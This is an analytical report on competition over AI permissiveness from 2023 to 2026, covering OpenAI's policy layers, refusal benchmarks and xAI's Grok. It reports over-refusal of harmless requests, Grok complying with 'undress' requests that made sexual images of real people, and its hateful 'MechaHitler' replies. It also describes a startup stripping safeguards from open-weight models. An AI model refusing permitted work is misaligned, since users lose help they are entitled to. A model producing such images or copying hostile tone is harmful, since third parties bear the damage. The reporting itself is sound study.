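# Competition over permissiveness among frontier AI providers, 2023 to 2026

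## What providers restrict, and three explanations for why they loosen

AI providers are companies that build or run large language models and image generators for the public or other businesses. All the large providers limit what their models will say, make or do on request. A model's permissiveness is how much its provider allows. From late 2023, some providers began to market permissiveness as a feature. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did so most openly with its chatbot Grok. Over the next three years, established providers, including ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, also loosened some of their rules, and limits later returned in several areas.

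People explain the loosening in three ways: providers were competing for users, correcting needless refusals, or giving way to political pressure. These explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because "loosening" can mean rewriting the written rules, training a model differently, or changing who gets access. A provider can do any one of these without the others.

### Where a provider can set limits

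The usage policy, which governs what customers may do with a provider's models rather than how the models behave, is usually the oldest layer. OpenAI's changelog for its policy goes back to February 2021. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 forbids non-consensual intimate content, weapons development, malicious cyber activity and political campaigning, among much else. OpenAI monitors use and can cut off customers who break the rules. It also grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions, so not every ban is a floor, meaning a limit that a provider keeps whatever the user or customer asks.

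A model specification is a provider's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI presented its first in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can lift them within a conversation. System rules rank second and also bind developers (the businesses that build on the model) and users, but OpenAI can vary them by product or age group. Developers' instructions rank third, followed by users' instructions and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Root and system rules carried equal authority until September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI put its ban on sexual content involving minors at root level and its rule against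 erotica at system level, where it could relax the rule for adults without changing any root rule.

Training shapes a model's responses, and it does not follow the specification exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the specification up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind the text or contradict it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also apply what it learned to new cases in ways nobody intended. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, presented tests that measure how well models follow the specification. An episode from June 2025 shows how loosely the specification, training and model behavior are connected. OpenAI deployed a new version of its o4-mini model to improve the length of responses, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring flagged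 more content.

Two further layers are quicker to change because neither needs retraining. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI used it in January 2026 to make the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational. The other is a set of filters, separate programs that check users' messages or the model's outputs and block some of them, without changing the model's own tendencies.

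Access rules determine who can use which model or setting. Under gated access, a provider releases a more permissive version only to users who pass a check, such as one on age or profession. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two such tiers of a security service in August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders of computer systems. Access rules can also tighten limits for a particular group. In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI cut back practical weapons information for under-18s at the end of October 2026, with some limits applying at any age.

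Last, a provider decides whether to release a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the provider's filters and system prompt, and train it not to refuse requests. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup whose business is built on this. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and within weeks Abliteration was selling a version without many of its safeguards. Releasing weights is the only choice on this list that a provider cannot reverse, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

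### One request through all the layers

In one example in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The correct response is a story with plenty of tension and no explicit detail. OpenAI's usage policies of November 2026, however, list no ban on erotica between adults. A customer who publishes explicit fiction doesn't break any of the listed rules unless they got it by circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, which the policies forbid.

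The two texts are a year apart, but they would be compatible even if they had the same date, because a policy that doesn't mention something does not require a model to produce it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), a review of how openly laboratories describe their models' intended behaviour, the usage policy prevails where it conflicts with the Spec, but that rule does not apply here because the two do not conflict.

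The trained model may match neither text. It may refuse, meaning it declines all or part of the request, or it may write the explicit scene. Suppose a developer runs a romance-fiction app and instructs the model to be explicit. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should still avoid explicit content because developers cannot override a system-level rule, though OpenAI could lift it with a single system message. A filter may also delete a story after the model writes it. If the user is fifteen, the rules for teenagers apply as well. A person running an open-weight model with its refusals removed gets the explicit version.

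So a headline that a provider "now allows erotica" could be true of one layer but not another. The details of the request matter just as much. If one of the passengers is a high-school student, OpenAI's root-level prohibition applies, with no exceptions. If the passengers are two real people who never agreed to appear in a sex scene, the story falls under the ban on non-consensual intimate content.

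### Three kinds of restriction

OpenAI sorts disallowed content by how many exceptions it allows. "Prohibited" content has none, and sexual content involving minors is the only entry. "Restricted" content, such as weapons instructions and private data, has one narrow exception, for translating or otherwise reworking text the user supplies. "Sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in artistic, medical, historical and similar contexts. This scheme is reasonable for instructing a model but less useful for understanding why a company loosens its restrictions, because it puts erotica and depictions of non-consensual sex under a single rule. Sorting content by who bears the harm would put them in separate categories.

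Some restrictions shield users from content, mainly erotica involving adults, but also gore and profanity. OpenAI's first Model Spec ruled out everything unfit for a professional setting, though Brown (2024) reported in the magazine *Reason* that the company was already considering a change. The person who would see this material is the one who asked for it, so the main reasons left to restrict it are that the user may be a minor, that someone may see it without wanting to, and that it may hurt the provider's reputation.

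Other restrictions apply to contested speech, meaning lawful expression on controversial political or social questions. Refusing has drawbacks for the public as well as the user, because a model that declines a topic for hundreds of millions of people affects which views are heard. Answering also has drawbacks, but they are spread across many people, and there is disagreement about whether they are drawbacks at all.

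The remaining restrictions protect third parties, people affected by a model's output who are neither its users nor its provider. They cover non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent), child abuse material, the use of someone's likeness or copyrighted work, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. Grok users, for example, turned ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of real people who, unlike the users, had not consented to them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes this episode.

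Most rules clearly fit one category, but some fit more than one. Hateful writing about a religious group is often lawful speech, but it also has targets, and OpenAI forbids it at root level while encouraging answers on divisive subjects. Limits on weapons information for teenagers protect both the teenager and anyone who might be shot.

Loosening one kind of restriction does not imply loosening the others, because an argument for loosening one may not justify loosening another. The argument that adults may read what they like supports allowing erotica, but not undressing a stranger's photograph. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February 2025 edition, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" on political and cultural questions but kept its limits on bomb-making instructions and violations of privacy. Eight months later, it was exploring a "grown-up mode" for erotica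 and gore while promising a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Similar distinctions appear in law. A European Union ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

Providers can set policy for each kind of restriction separately, but a single model has to learn all of them, and the o4-mini episode suggests that a change with one aim can shift behaviour elsewhere. A provider that means to loosen only political answers therefore has to check that the model's other behaviour hasn't changed.

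The kinds of restriction also differ in who can push back. A user who dislikes a refusal can switch to a rival, but the woman in the photograph is not a customer and has no such option. If market pressure works on restrictions at all, it should weaken the ones that annoy paying users, while limits that protect third parties will have to depend on law, public anger, nervous business customers, or the provider's own resolve.

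### Three explanations and what each predicts

If competition drives loosening, a provider should relax its restrictions soon after a more permissive rival gains users, and should relax them on the same things the rival allows. It should drop restrictions that users notice. It should keep the change while the rival prospers and reverse it if the rival retreats or permissiveness starts to lose customers. OpenAI describes a similar mechanism in the Model Spec, where it trusts that developers with overly restrictive rules will be "less competitive in an open market", though it is describing its customers there, not itself. Musk has been blunter. Chepkorir (2026), in *xAI Reins In Grok After Explicit Content Spiral*, reported that he defended Grok's looser rules on business grounds, citing the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats as a comparison. This explanation is hard to confirm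 because rivals also gain users through price and quality, so a well-timed change is weak evidence unless the rival was winning users through permissiveness.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. In OpenAI's example, a user types "legal insider trading" and gets a lecture on crime, although a company's staff may lawfully trade its shares under certain rules. Correcting over-refusal lowers the share of harmless requests that a model refuses without raising the share of harmful requests that it helps with, which means the model has become better at telling the two apart. If a provider merely makes its model more willing to comply, the first share also falls, but the second rises.

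Corrections should arrive with new models and training methods, regardless of what rivals or governments are doing. They should appear wherever innocent requests resemble dangerous ones, including in security and chemistry, where the limits protect third parties. They should also last, since nobody has a reason to want the mistakes back. A provider may still decide that some mistakes are worth making. For example, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's new limits for teenagers apply even to a question that "appears harmless".

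The test depends on agreement about which requests are harmless, which is easy to reach for insider trading but not for erotica. "Correction" is also a poor word for allowing erotica, because a model that declined the explicit train story in 2025 was applying OpenAI's rule rather than misreading the request, and allowing the story means changing that rule.

Political pressure should produce a different pattern, with changes that follow elections, executive orders and investigations and concentrate on contested speech, which is what politicians complain about when they accuse a chatbot of bias. The changes should weaken or reverse when power changes hands. Political pressure gives a provider little reason to allow erotica and none to allow intimate images of strangers.

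One change can have several causes. OpenAI's "intellectual freedom" update came just over three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, which fits the political explanation. But OpenAI had also promised to revise the document, and it credited outside feedback and its own research. Changes that only some of the explanations predict are more useful for telling them apart. For example, correcting over-refusal would not increase harmful help, and political pressure on speech does not explain a loosened rule on sexual content.

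Companies' stated reasons are limited evidence of why they loosen restrictions. OpenAI routinely says that it updates its usage policies so that they are not too restrictive or so that they protect users better, an explanation that covers both loosening and tightening. The dates of changes are also imperfect evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI stopped writing a blog post for every Model Spec update, and any provider can change a filter or a system prompt without telling anyone.

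### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | xAI introduces Grok |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI revises its usage policies |
| May 2024 | OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec |
| January 2025 | The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its open-weight model R1 |
| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI adds "intellectual freedom" to the Model Spec |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its safety framework to allow adjustments if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
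| July 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI releases the open-weight gpt-oss models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces plans to allow erotica for verified adults |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI adopts one set of usage policies for all its products |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI adds rules for teenagers to the Model Spec |
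| Late 2025 to early 2026 | X users make sexualised images of real people with Grok, as Vergnolle recounts |
| Mid-January 2026 | xAI restricts Grok's image tools, as Chepkorir reports |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI offers two Daybreak access tiers to approved security defenders |
| 31 August 2026 | Abliteration launches its version of GLM-5.3, as Wright reports |
| End of October 2026 | OpenAI tightens limits on weapons information, as Constantin reports |
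| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the changes in force from this date |
| Early December 2026 | The EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect, as Vergnolle notes |

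## Changes in how often models refuse controversial requests

Outsiders have measured permissiveness mostly on contested speech, because anyone can send a model a few hundred political requests and count the refusals. Four such projects ran between 2024 and 2026. The three that tested xAI's models found them among the least likely to refuse. Results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models vary widely, in large part because the projects made different requests and counted evasive answers differently.

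### Which models refuse least

A developer known as xlr8harder launched SpeechMap in April 2025 to compare how chatbots handle political criticism, civil rights and protest, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots* (2025). SpeechMap sends every model the same requests for contentious writing. Another AI model then classifies each response as "complete" if it does what the user asked, "evasive" if it sidesteps the task or "denial" if it refuses. A model's score is its share of complete responses. By 2026 the project held 569,000 responses from 269 models, or roughly 2,100 per model.

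At launch, xAI's Grok 3 completed 96.2% of the prompts, compared with 71.3% across all tested models, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. Around the end of 2025, Mistral Large 3, from the French developer Mistral AI, scored 98.1% on SpeechMap and Grok 4 scored 98%. The two models were level, since the difference amounts to about two responses in 2,100.

SpeechMap also computes an index for each laboratory. It groups the laboratory's releases by month and takes a six-month exponential moving average, which gives the newest month the most weight. In the first ranking of 19 laboratories, xAI came first, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

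Mistral overtook xAI in the first half of 2026, after the release of Grok 4.20. That model scored 98.2% in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering, but only 62.6% with reasoning switched off. An illustrative calculation shows how far one uneven release can move an index. Suppose that xAI's index stood at 95, that the two modes count equally, and that the newest month has a weight of 0.286, the standard choice for a six-period average (2 divided by 7). The two modes average 80.4, so the new index is

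0.286 × 80.4 + 0.714 × 95 ≈ 90.8

With those assumptions, xAI would need three more months of releases averaging 98% to return above 95%. The change at the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that xAI had become more cautious. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned only the reasoning mode, and notes that most of the highest-scoring models were still xAI's. After an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast, scored low, xAI changed the model's system prompt and asked for a retest.

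The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested eight models in August and September 2025 on 64 lawful but controversial prompts (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025). Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, for instance that Europe's colonial past is to blame for poverty today, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. People rather than a judge model sorted the responses. Grok 4 answered all 64 prompts. Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 each answered 95%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 91%, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 80% each, Claude Sonnet 4 73% and Alibaba's Qwen3 53%.

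The think tank's published ranking, from October 2025, has a different order:

| Rank | Model | Overall score | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4 | 65.2% | 100% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 60.3% | 80% |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.6% | 73% |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4% | 91% |
| 5 | Llama 4 | 57.9% | 95% |
| 6 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 45.8% | 95% |
| 7 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.5% | 80% |
| 8 | Qwen3 | 21.9% | 53% |

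The overall score comes from 27 questions, most of them about company policy, transparency and support for users. The prompts account for only 16 of the 66 available points, which is why Mistral could come sixth despite answering nearly all of them. ChatGPT's model ranks above Google's even though it refuses more often.

### Whether refusals fell

A ranking cannot show that a provider loosened. That takes a similar test at two dates, and the Future of Free Speech had tried a smaller set of prompts on three companies' models in February 2024:

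| Company | All prompts answered, 2024 | All prompts answered, 2025 | Facebook posts written, 2024 | Facebook posts written, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 33% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 56% | 68% |

Averaged over the three companies, refusals fell from about 49% of prompts in 2024 to about 19% in 2025. The researchers added prompts between the two rounds, so some of the fall could come from the new questions. The share of requests for arguments, the easier kind, barely changed, so a shift towards easier requests does not explain the fall. Anthropic's figures imply that this share was about 36% in 2024, and it was 37.5% in 2025. Anthropic's drop in refusals was entirely in requests for Facebook posts, because in 2024 Claude already supplied every argument but refused to write any of the posts.

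Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues report that Meta found a drop in refusals on debated political and social topics, from 7% of prompts for Llama 3.3 to less than 2% for Llama 4.

OpenAI's record is less clear. In April 2025, xlr8harder observed that OpenAI's models had become less permissive over time, particularly on politics. The GPT-4.1 models, released two months after OpenAI added "intellectual freedom" to its Model Spec, were somewhat more accommodating but still less permissive than the company's earlier releases. This appears to conflict with the rise from 71% to 80%. A dip followed by a recovery would fit both results, since the think tank's table has no measurements of OpenAI's models between early 2024 and GPT-5.

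It is also unclear how much GPT-5 itself changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia pages word for word. The 3,121 pages cover 421 social issues in an encyclopedic tone, so a refusal is unlikely to be a reaction to abusive wording. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which is consistent with OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as refusing less.

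However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, against 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, nearly all of the difference between the models disappears, leaving rates of about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real cause, because GPT-4.1 declined a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long yet repeated longer articles more than 380 times. If they are right, OpenAI did loosen its treatment of sensitive material; otherwise, it mostly reduced refusals to copy long texts, which has little to do with contested speech.

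### Refusals that depend on the topic or the country

AI Watchman also detected increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no such rise in GPT-5. On 2 September, GPT-5's refusals of abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and it objected to "detailed medical instructions or dosages". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion reached 30% about a week later.

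These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, and the jump in GPT-5's abortion figure came from only two. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. It refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and dodged the request the other 12, but it never refused a control page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page without objection in the regular rounds. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. They note that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills in the same week, but have no evidence of a link.

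Variation between repeated runs is also a reason for caution about smaller tests. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked each question once, and the seven-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 amounts to four prompts out of 64, so it may be due to that variation. Anthropic's 37-point rise since 2024 is much too large to explain that way.

How often models refuse a request can depend as much on the country it concerns as on its topic. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board is a panel of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, and Meta pays for it through an independent trust. Its researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities.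 Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or don't enforce them.

The models refused 14% of the requests about permissive places and 34% of those about restrictive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive place as for a permissive one. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the sample included only ten places. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking.

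Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III in all five attempts for each, but wrote none against China's president, Xi Jinping. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", even though it wrote flyers against Trump. A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore poor evidence of its provider's policy.

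The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

A company's own average refusal rate may be a poor guide to what a particular user will experience. Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of requests on political and social topics, but the model refused every request for a flyer about the King of Thailand.

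Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern of refusals following local law. It has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board could not determine what caused any of these differences, though training data, later training or deliberate company policy could explain them. The study took place at a single date, so it cannot show whether the differences were growing or shrinking.

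### Why OpenAI and Anthropic score so differently

| Project | Request | Treatment of evasive answers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMap | Write contentious text | Separate category that earns no credit | 16th of 19 laboratories | 18th of 19 laboratories |
| Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues | Give arguments or write a Facebook post | Accepted if they engage, refused if they contradict the request | 80% answered | 73% answered |
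| Dai and colleagues | Repeat a Wikipedia page | Left out of the refusal rate | 1.2% refused (GPT-5) | Not tested |
| Oversight Board | Write a flyer or limerick against the authorities | Counted as refusals | 23% to 24% refused (GPT-5.2) | 16% to 59% refused (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The choice of prompts probably explains most of the variation in Anthropic's results. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied all the arguments that the Future of Free Speech requested but wrote only 58% of the Facebook posts. SpeechMap's prompts are for finished contentious text, some of it broadly offensive, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 29% of them with reasoning turned off. These results are consistent because Claude is much more likely to explain a position than to campaign for it. Prompt choice also affects other companies' results. In the Oversight Board's test, models refused more than 90% of requests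 to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, whichever kind of country the requests concerned.

Whether evasive answers count as refusals matters more for OpenAI. With GPT-5, the company introduced "safe completions", a training method that favours a limited but acceptable answer over a flat refusal. When asked to repeat a page, GPT-5 may offer a neutral summary or a version with passages removed. AI Watchman identifies refusals by set phrases such as "I can't repeat", so it does not count a summary without one as a refusal. The Board's classifiers did count responses that dodged the task as refusals. A provider that replaces refusals with evasive answers can therefore lower its refusal rate in AI Watchman's data but not in the Board's.

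Some evasions are hard for a user to notice. The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025) describes an experiment at Princeton University in which researchers asked models for social media posts opposing a given view. Some models instead wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time.

SpeechMap's change of judge shows how much its results depend on which model marks the responses. In 2026 the project replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, mainly because this cut the cost of judging one model from $9.91 to $0.66. The new judge then re-marked all the stored responses. About 31,000 of the 569,000 judgements (5%) changed, and about 97% of those changes moved a response into or out of the "evasive" category. Fewer than 900 judgements switched between "complete" and "denial".

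The changes nearly cancelled out across all models, and the share of complete responses went from 63.8% to 63.6%. But Anthropic's index dropped from 42.9 to 39.3, the largest change for any laboratory, and the company fell from 19th to 20th place. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was near the bottom of the table, went from 27.1% to 20.8%, losing about a quarter of its score even though its responses had not changed.

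Using an xAI model as the judge could bias a ranking that xAI often leads, but xAI's own index moved by no more than a point when the judge changed. The stable totals are less reassuring than they seem, because SpeechMap required that a new judge not shift existing scores very far. In a trial on 400 responses, drawn equally from each category and so rich in difficult cases, most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. SpeechMap can confidently separate a model at 98% from one at 40%, but differences of two or three points mean little.

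All four projects worked mainly through APIs, the interfaces that developers use to connect their software to a model, so the often cited gap between developer access and the consumer chatbot cannot explain much of the conflict between their results. Relying on APIs does limit what the scores show about ChatGPT. AI Watchman ran the same Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which flagged 2.4% of them, twice GPT-5's refusal rate. Most flags were for violence, and one was on an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. If ChatGPT applies the filter as Dai and colleagues assume, its users are blocked more often than GPT-5's score implies.

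Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues checked for such a gap by typing 12 prompts into each chatbot. They found no significant difference, but 12 prompts are too few to detect a gap of a few percentage points.

### How far providers converged on the most permissive rival

If established providers had been matching Grok, their scores should have approached its near-perfect ones. Google's came closest, as its models went from answering 46% of the Future of Free Speech's prompts to 91%, and Google ranked third on SpeechMap's index after the change of judge. Mistral drew level with xAI, but it started close because, according to SpeechMap, its models had minimal restrictions from the earliest releases.

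OpenAI gained nine points between 2024 and 2025 but was still some way behind. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. Anthropic doubled its rate in one test and stayed near the bottom in the other. SpeechMap's overall completion rate fell from 71% in April 2025 to about 64% in 2026. The mix of models changed as the collection grew, so the fall does not prove that models became more restrictive, but it also does not suggest that the industry was moving towards xAI's position.

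The evidence suggests that the companies that refused most in 2024 loosened most, partly catching up with the others. Competition could explain this, but so could the correction of over-refusal, since a model that would not write any Facebook post on a lawful controversy had much to correct. Political pressure is also possible, because the 2025 tests came after Trump's return to office. The comparison covers only two dates and three companies, so it cannot separate these causes.

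Anthropic's position counts against a strong version of the competitive explanation. By 2025 the company had more than 300,000 business customers, according to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, even though its models were among the least willing to write contentious political text. Those customers bought Claude without requiring a Grok-like score on SpeechMap.

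## How xAI sold Grok on having fewer restrictions

Unlike Anthropic, xAI advertised permissiveness from the day it introduced its chatbot. In its launch post, *Announcing Grok* (3 November 2023), xAI promised that Grok would have "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The company had good reason to compete on something other than quality. Making a model refuse less is much cheaper than making it more capable, and xAI's model, developed in about four months, trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 on all four benchmarks in the post, by xAI's own figures.

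xAI put a different selling point first, though: Grok could draw on posts from X, Musk's social network, in real time. The company also qualified its promise. It wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it said it would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. That left a wide range of lawful material that rival chatbots declined, and xAI's later products moved into it step by step.

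### From spicy questions to "Spicy" mode

Grok generated only text until August 2024, when xAI released Grok-2, which could also generate images using Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" Fortune (2024) attributed the boast to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails, and judged from the images Musk's fans were gleefully sharing that this hands-off approach was central to the product's appeal. However, fans who post on X are a poor sample of users. Image generation made Grok's permissiveness matter more to third parties, because a generated picture can show a real person doing something they never did.

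Grok 3 followed in February 2025, and the chatbot now had an "Unhinged Mode". Fortune (2025) reported that Musk presented the looser guardrails as a matter of principle, saying that they made Grok a "maximally truth-seeking AI". But users who read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left visible, found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that the company removed the line once people pointed it out and that Musk had no part in it.

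Grok later gained several other personality modes. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a review of whether the chatbot is suitable for young people, lists conspiracy, argumentative, romantic and "sexy" modes alongside one for kids. In mid-2025, xAI added Ani, an anime-style companion in a lace choker and a sleeveless black dress. Business Insider described a flirtatious female avatar that could strip on command. Up to this point, most of the sexual material involved invented characters and adults who chose to talk to them, but offering a kids' mode meant that xAI also had to keep children away from the adult modes.

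In August 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting. According to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025), an xAI employee wrote on X that the setting "can do nudity" and that the tool would make photorealistic videos of people, then deleted both posts. Musk described Grok Imagine as "optimized for maximum fun". Within days of the launch, Ticong reported in *From Taylor to Scarlett* (2025) that the setting could produce deepfake clips of celebrities without their consent.

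xAI first used "spicy" to describe questions that other chatbots wouldn't answer. Less than two years later, it used the word for a nudity setting that worked on the likenesses of real people who had never agreed to appear. xAI marketed both as fun, without distinguishing a rude joke from a fake sex video of a real person.

Musk also made a commercial argument, the videotape comparison that Chepkorir reported. *Grok's nonconsensual porn problem is part of a long, gross legacy* quotes his post: "VHS won in the end, in part because they allowed spicy mode". The essay says this is partly true. The porn industry backed VHS, whose tapes held more than Betamax's, and later helped spread streaming video, online payments and Blu-ray discs.

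The comparison is weaker for chatbots. VHS and Betamax were incompatible, so a household that bought a VHS player for one kind of film had to buy or rent all its other films on VHS too. But a chatbot user can use Grok for erotica and ChatGPT for work, in which case permissiveness brings xAI only some of that person's business.

### The push for users' time

In February 2026, the Washington Post described how this strategy had worked inside the company. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and internal documents. Some of these people spoke anonymously. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

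After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices, pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Two people said he repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot. Refusals often end conversations, so a company that manages by this metric has an incentive to refuse less, whatever the request. The metric also doesn't count people who appear in Grok's images but never use the app.

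The companions' instructions, which the reporters obtained from the source code of Grok's website and verified, fit this aim closely. Ani's instructions called for extreme jealousy and for the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and permitted explicit talk. Another companion was to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Sex was one of several techniques in the code for keeping people in the chat, though users and Musk talked mostly about Ani's sexual side.

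xAI also changed what Grok learned from. Hundreds of workers, whom the company calls AI tutors, label Grok's outputs so that later training can improve them. According to three people, xAI originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said that the rule had changed by summer 2025. One, who worked on the image generator, had permission to label AI-made nudes. Another said that the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence. xAI cannot undo training of this kind by editing a system prompt.

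Weeks before Musk officially left government, xAI asked staff who worked on training data to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent content. The company was therefore preparing for such material before he returned full-time, and the push to increase the time users spent on Grok probably sped up a change that had already begun.

Few people at xAI had the job of raising safety objections. Two people said that its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's task was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the comparison needs some care. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025.

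The warnings came largely from safety teams at X, who repeatedly told management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. In a lawsuit against Musk and his companies, New Mexico similarly alleges that they ignored warnings from staff. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported the lawsuit on 1 December.

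In January 2026, Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and that its adult settings allowed upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans" in the United States. One worker, however, had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that xAI had a problem with real people's images well before it built the editing tools into X in December 2025, which led to the scandal of the following weeks.

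The Post obtained a copy of the waiver and the companions' instructions, and both match what the former employees described. These documents make the account harder to dismiss, even though former employees may have grievances and only two people vouch for the metric.

### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI also adjusted Grok's permissiveness through its system prompt. In July 2025 that went badly wrong. Musk announced on a Friday that xAI had improved Grok significantly, and by the following Tuesday the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts.

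xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation, which blamed three passages in the prompt. One had Grok tell it like it is, unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The second had it match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply like a human and "keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances in order to be engaging. So a hateful post could draw a hateful reply, since that was the tone to match. Only the first passage was about permissiveness, and the other two were about holding a reader's interest.

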